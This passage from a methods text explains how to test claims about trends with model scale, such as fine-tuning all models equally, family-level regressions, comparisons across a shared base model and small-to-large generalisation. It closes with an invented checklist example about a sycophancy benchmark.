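Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that much of the newer models' lead on MMLU depends on its format, in which the model picks one of four lettered options. The newer models seem to be better at answering lettered questions, not more knowledgeable. Researchers usually score ARC Challenge and HellaSwag (a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage) by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the full answers. Scored that way, the newer and older models differed by at most 1.2 points. When the same questions were rewritten in MMLU's format,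 the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Scoring MMLU by the probabilities of full answers shrank the gap from 6.8 points to 0.8.

Fine-tuning also changed the apparent effect of scale. Before fine-tuning, the older models' MMLU accuracy stayed near chance up to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B, and then rose, a pattern researchers call "emergence". After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, the rise began at 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, close to Pythia 410M, and a straight line in log C accounted for 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. The Pythia models, which had all scored near chance, now followed much the same upward trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Fine-tuning all the models equally can therefore reveal an effect of size as well as remove a false one.

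### When fine-tuning erases a real difference

The method assumes that after enough task training, earlier differences in exposure to the task no longer matter. But the same training might teach a weaker model something that a stronger one had learned in a more general way. Suppose better pretraining data had taught the newer models to reason more carefully about quantities. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems could teach the older models to do the same on GSM8K, and the gap would close even though it had reflected a real difference in ability.

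The results for different question formats make this unlikely for MMLU, but there is no equivalent evidence for GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also estimated how much of the newer models' lead did not come from task training. For GSM8K the estimate was 0.0 points, with a standard error of 3.2, so a real advantage of 6 points is still compatible with the data. But accuracy still rose steeply with compute after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not simply make all the models alike.

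Too little relevant training causes the opposite error. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed six wrong options from each question, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 to 1.6 points, and the remaining lead was no longer statistically significant. A gap that remains after fine-tuning may therefore mean only that the fine-tuning data did not match the test.

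The fine-tuning can also introduce a recipe difference. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for models above 10 billion parameters. They also lowered it for several smaller models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, whose accuracy fell after fine-tuning at the usual rate. A wider search for good learning rates barely changed the gap between newer and older models. They did not run the same check on the trend across model sizes, where changing the learning rate at 10 billion parameters could create a sudden step in accuracy.

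To apply the method to a reversal, a researcher would fine-tune every size in the family and plot the scores again. If the reversal survives training on enough relevant data, unequal exposure to the task probably didn't cause it. If it disappears, the result is harder to interpret. For instance, after training on thousands of examples of resisting pressure from users, models of every size might score 95% on a sycophancy test, whether size or recipe had caused the original reversal. For research on behaviour, it is safer to use data that teach the test's format but contain no examples of the behaviour.

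### Modelling the differences between families

Fine-tuning 56 models took about 10,000 GPU-hours, so many researchers would prefer to correct the scores statistically. In Observational Scaling Laws, the method developed by Ruan and colleagues, all families share a few underlying skills but differ in how efficiently they turn compute into those skills. In slightly simplified notation,

$$S_m = u_f\log C_m + v_f \qquad\qquad y_m = \sigma(\beta^\top S_m + \alpha)$$

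S_m is a short list of skill levels for model m, and u_f and v_f describe the efficiency of its family f. The second equation converts skills to a score y_m on a new task, using an S-shaped function σ that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The weights β, which measure how much the task depends on each skill, are the same for every family.

Ruan and colleagues calculated the skills from standard benchmark scores using principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the variation. For 77 base models from 21 families, three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within families, it rose almost linearly with log compute.

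They fitted the second equation to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. They also published forecasts that held up well for later models, including Llama 3.1 405B. However, each prediction starts from the stronger model's own benchmark scores. The success therefore shows that a model's scores on one set of tasks can predict its scores on another, but it doesn't show what extra parameters do.

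Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, predict a larger model's scores before anyone has trained it, using as little as one smaller model from its family. They also treat parameters N and tokens D separately instead of combining them as compute. The level of skill k in family i is

$$\theta_{ik} = \alpha_{ik} + \beta_{k1}\log N + \beta_{k2}\log D + \beta_{k3}\log N\log D$$

Each family has its own constant α for each skill, which accounts for hidden features of its recipe such as data quality. The three slopes are the same for all families, and base and instruction-tuned versions count as separate families. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted the model to data from 30 families and 12 benchmarks. With data from only the smallest model in a family, they often predicted the results of its larger models better than simpler methods did.

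Pooling families also reduces the collinearity problem, because it adds variation in the ratio of tokens to parameters that a single family may lack. Sloth found that a skill it labelled "reasoning" depended mainly on model size, while "knowledge" depended on both size and token count. These estimates are only as reliable as the assumption that extra parameters have the same effect in every family.

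### What a constant per family leaves in

Giving each family its own constant removes a recipe difference only if the difference affects every size equally. In this invented example, each fourfold increase in size truly adds 5 points, and family B has an ingredient worth 12 points that family A lacks. In one version, B's developer uses the ingredient at every size. In the other, the developer uses it only at the largest size.

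| | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 16 billion | 64 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 40 | 45 | 50 | – |
| Family B, ingredient at every size | – | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| Family B, ingredient at the largest size only | – | 45 | 50 | 67 |

When B has the ingredient at every size, a single line through all six models has a slope of 8.3 points per fourfold increase. The slope is too steep because B has both the better recipe and the larger models. Giving each family its own constant lowers the slope to 5.0, the true value.

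When only B's largest model has the ingredient, fitting a single line again gives a slope of 8.3, but fitting a separate constant for each family lowers it only to 8.0. The constant moves B's whole curve up or down, so it can't correct a single point. Separate slopes don't help either, because B's slope would be 11 and the family would just look very efficient. Ruan and colleagues list differences in efficiency within a family among the factors their assumptions ignore.

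These models also restrict the shape that a trend can have. In Observational Scaling Laws, the quantity inside σ is linear in log compute within each family, so the predicted score can rise or fall but cannot reverse direction. The same is true of Sloth at a fixed token count. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, Sloth's product term allows one reversal, but only in the same way for every family trained at that ratio. A reversal in one family and a recipe change at one size both appear as a gap between a model's actual and predicted scores. A large gap is still useful because it identifies the model whose training is worth examining.

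### Adding the recipe to the regression

A researcher who knows how the models' recipes differ can include those differences in the regression. Liu and colleagues did this with their 92 open models.

Differences in recipe could explain a reversal in one model family even though accounting for them, in addition to size and tokens, reduced the average prediction error across many models by only 3 to 28%. If one model out of 92 had special post-training that added 20 points to its score, a regression that allowed for it would reduce the average error by only about 0.2 points, but those 20 points could create the entire reversal in a plot of that model's family.

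The approach also assumes that developers have published the relevant features separately for each model size, which they rarely do for the data mixture. A feature recorded only once for a whole family, like a constant, can't account for differences between the sizes within it.

Researchers who train their own models often leave out details too. Li and colleagues checked 51 papers on scaling, most of them about language models.

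| What the paper provides | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A description of the training set-up | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in its equations | 36 |
| A description of the evaluation | 29 |
| A description of how the authors fitted the curve | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or checkpoints | 17 |

Fifteen papers did not explain how they counted parameters or training compute, and such details can change a study's conclusion. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase data more slowly than model size, while the Chinchilla study later advised increasing both at the same rate. According to Li and colleagues, later researchers reproduced both answers by changing the learning-rate warm-up and decay, the parameters they counted and a few other training settings. Without those details, a reader could easily have mistaken the disagreement for a fact about scale.

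### Comparing models that share a base

Pretraining is usually the least documented part of a recipe, but a researcher can cancel its effect by comparing only models made from the same base model. Statisticians call this conditioning on the base model. Suppose that version j of base model i scores

$$y_{ij} = p_i + d_i R_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here p_i is everything the version inherits from pretraining, R_ij is 1 if the version received a given kind of post-training, and d_i is the effect of that post-training. Subtracting the scores of two versions of the same model removes p_i, even if we don't know what went into pretraining.

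The subtraction also removes the effect of size, because all versions of a base model have the same number of parameters. Conditioning on the base model can therefore measure the effect of post-training at each size, but not the effect of size itself. If the d_i are similar at every size, differences among them did not cause the reversal, and the researcher can look for the cause in pretraining or in which sizes received the post-training. If one d_i is much larger than the rest, post-training is a plausible cause, although the same procedure may have worked better on that model.

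Maia Polo and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning improved instruction-following skill in every family they plotted, but had no consistent effect on reasoning. Subtracting one average effect of instruction tuning from every model's reasoning score would therefore be a mistake.

A better comparison is possible when an outside group has post-trained several sizes. Vicuna, for example, includes chat versions of LLaMA 1's 7B and 13B models, which were pretrained with the same token count and learning rate. If Vicuna's developers used the same data and settings for both, a difference between the two chat models would be better evidence about size than most comparisons of released models. But two sizes can't show a reversal, and outside groups rarely post-train a whole family up to its largest model.

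### Whether recipe effects are stable across sizes

The remaining option is to measure a recipe's effect on small models, which take little compute to train, and subtract it from the large model's score. This works only if the effect is the same at both sizes. In the false U from earlier, the largest model scored 55 and the next largest scored 40, but only the largest had extra post-training. If that post-training adds 20 points to a 1-billion-parameter model, subtracting 20 from the largest model's score gives 35, and the recovery disappears. But if the benefit shrinks by 4 points with every fourfold increase in size, it adds only 8 points at 64 billion parameters. The corrected score is then 47, which is still above 40, so the recovery is real.

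In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether changing the training data affects small and large models in the same way. They trained models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets, using the Chinchilla rule to set token counts. Six datasets came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and four were produced by methods for selecting useful text. They then measured each model's loss on six test sets and calculated how closely the smaller models' losses tracked the 760M model's across the training datasets.

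The 57M models used 175 times less compute than the 760M models, but the losses of the two sizes were generally highly correlated. The correlation could be high even when a small model's accuracy was no better than guessing, which suggests that loss is a better measure than accuracy for this kind of comparison. The correlation was weaker on SQuAD (questions about a passage) and TriviaQA (trivia questions), especially for the 40M models.

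This helps a developer choose between datasets, since the best dataset for a small model will often be the best for a large one. Subtracting a dataset's effect also requires the gaps between datasets to be the same size in both models. Suppose three datasets give a small model losses of 4.0, 3.8 and 3.6 and a large model losses of 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8. The correlation is perfect, but the gap between the worst and best datasets is 0.4 for the small model and only 0.2 for the large one. Subtracting the small model's gap from the large model's result would correct for twice the real effect.

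The largest model in the study is also far smaller than those in most disputed reversals, and the study varied only the pretraining data. DataDecide found that the curves for different datasets often cross as models grow, and the effects of post-training can be even less stable. In Anthropic's experiments, RLHF lowered the small models' benchmark scores and raised the large ones', so a correction measured on the small models would have had the wrong sign for the large ones.

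When nobody knows how large an effect is at the relevant model size, a reader can calculate how large it would have to be to explain the results. In the false U, post-training would have to add at least 15 points at 64 billion parameters to account for the whole recovery. The reader can then judge whether 15 points is plausible by looking at how much similar post-training has changed the scores of other models of about that size.

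### A checklist for reversal claims

Suppose a developer releases Alder, an invented family of models with 2, 8, 32 and 128 billion parameters. A 500-question test measures how often a model keeps a correct answer after a user objects to it. The developer announces that this resistance to pressure falls with size up to 32B, but that "scale then fixes the problem". Outside researchers test the base models and also give each one the same instruction tuning, with a learning rate suited to its size and no examples of users objecting. All scores below are percentages.

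| | 2B | 8B | 32B | 128B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's post-training | Distillation | Distillation | Distillation | Reinforcement learning |
| Released models | 72 | 66 | 60 | 78 |
| Base models | 50 | 52 | 53 | 55 |
| Base models after the same instruction tuning | 61 | 60 | 62 | 65 |

A reader can check the claim with seven questions.

| Question | Answer for Alder |
|---|---|
| What does the claim mean by scale? | The developer means parameters, but compared the released models as they are. |
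| What else changed where the curve turns? | The post-training method. Token counts are equal, and the developer does not describe the data mixture for each size. |
| Is the turn larger than the noise? | Yes for the choice of questions. The rise of 18 points is about six standard errors. There is only one training run per size. |
| Do the base models turn at the same size? | No, they improve slightly throughout. |
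| Does the turn survive equal further training? | No. The rise from 32B to 128B shrinks to 3 points, about one standard error. |
| How large a recipe effect would explain the turn? | 15 points, if size accounts for the other 3. |
| Does the turn appear in a family with an unrelated recipe? | Nobody has checked. |

Compared with the outside researchers' equal tuning, the developer's own post-training gave a score 2 points lower at 32B and 13 points higher at 128B, which could account for the 15 points. The most likely reason is the change from distillation to reinforcement learning, though the same reinforcement learning might have helped a 32B model less.

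The fall from 72 to 60 has a different explanation, because the developer used distillation for all three of those models. This fall also disappears after equal tuning, so distillation may have worked less well as the models grew, or the developer may have used different data at each size.

Alder's results support choosing the released 128B model over the 32B one if resistance to pressure matters, but they give little reason to expect a 512B model to do even better. The developer could test its claim about scale by giving the 32B base model the same reinforcement learning as the 128B model. If the 32B model then scored close to 78, the change of method would explain nearly all of the recovery.
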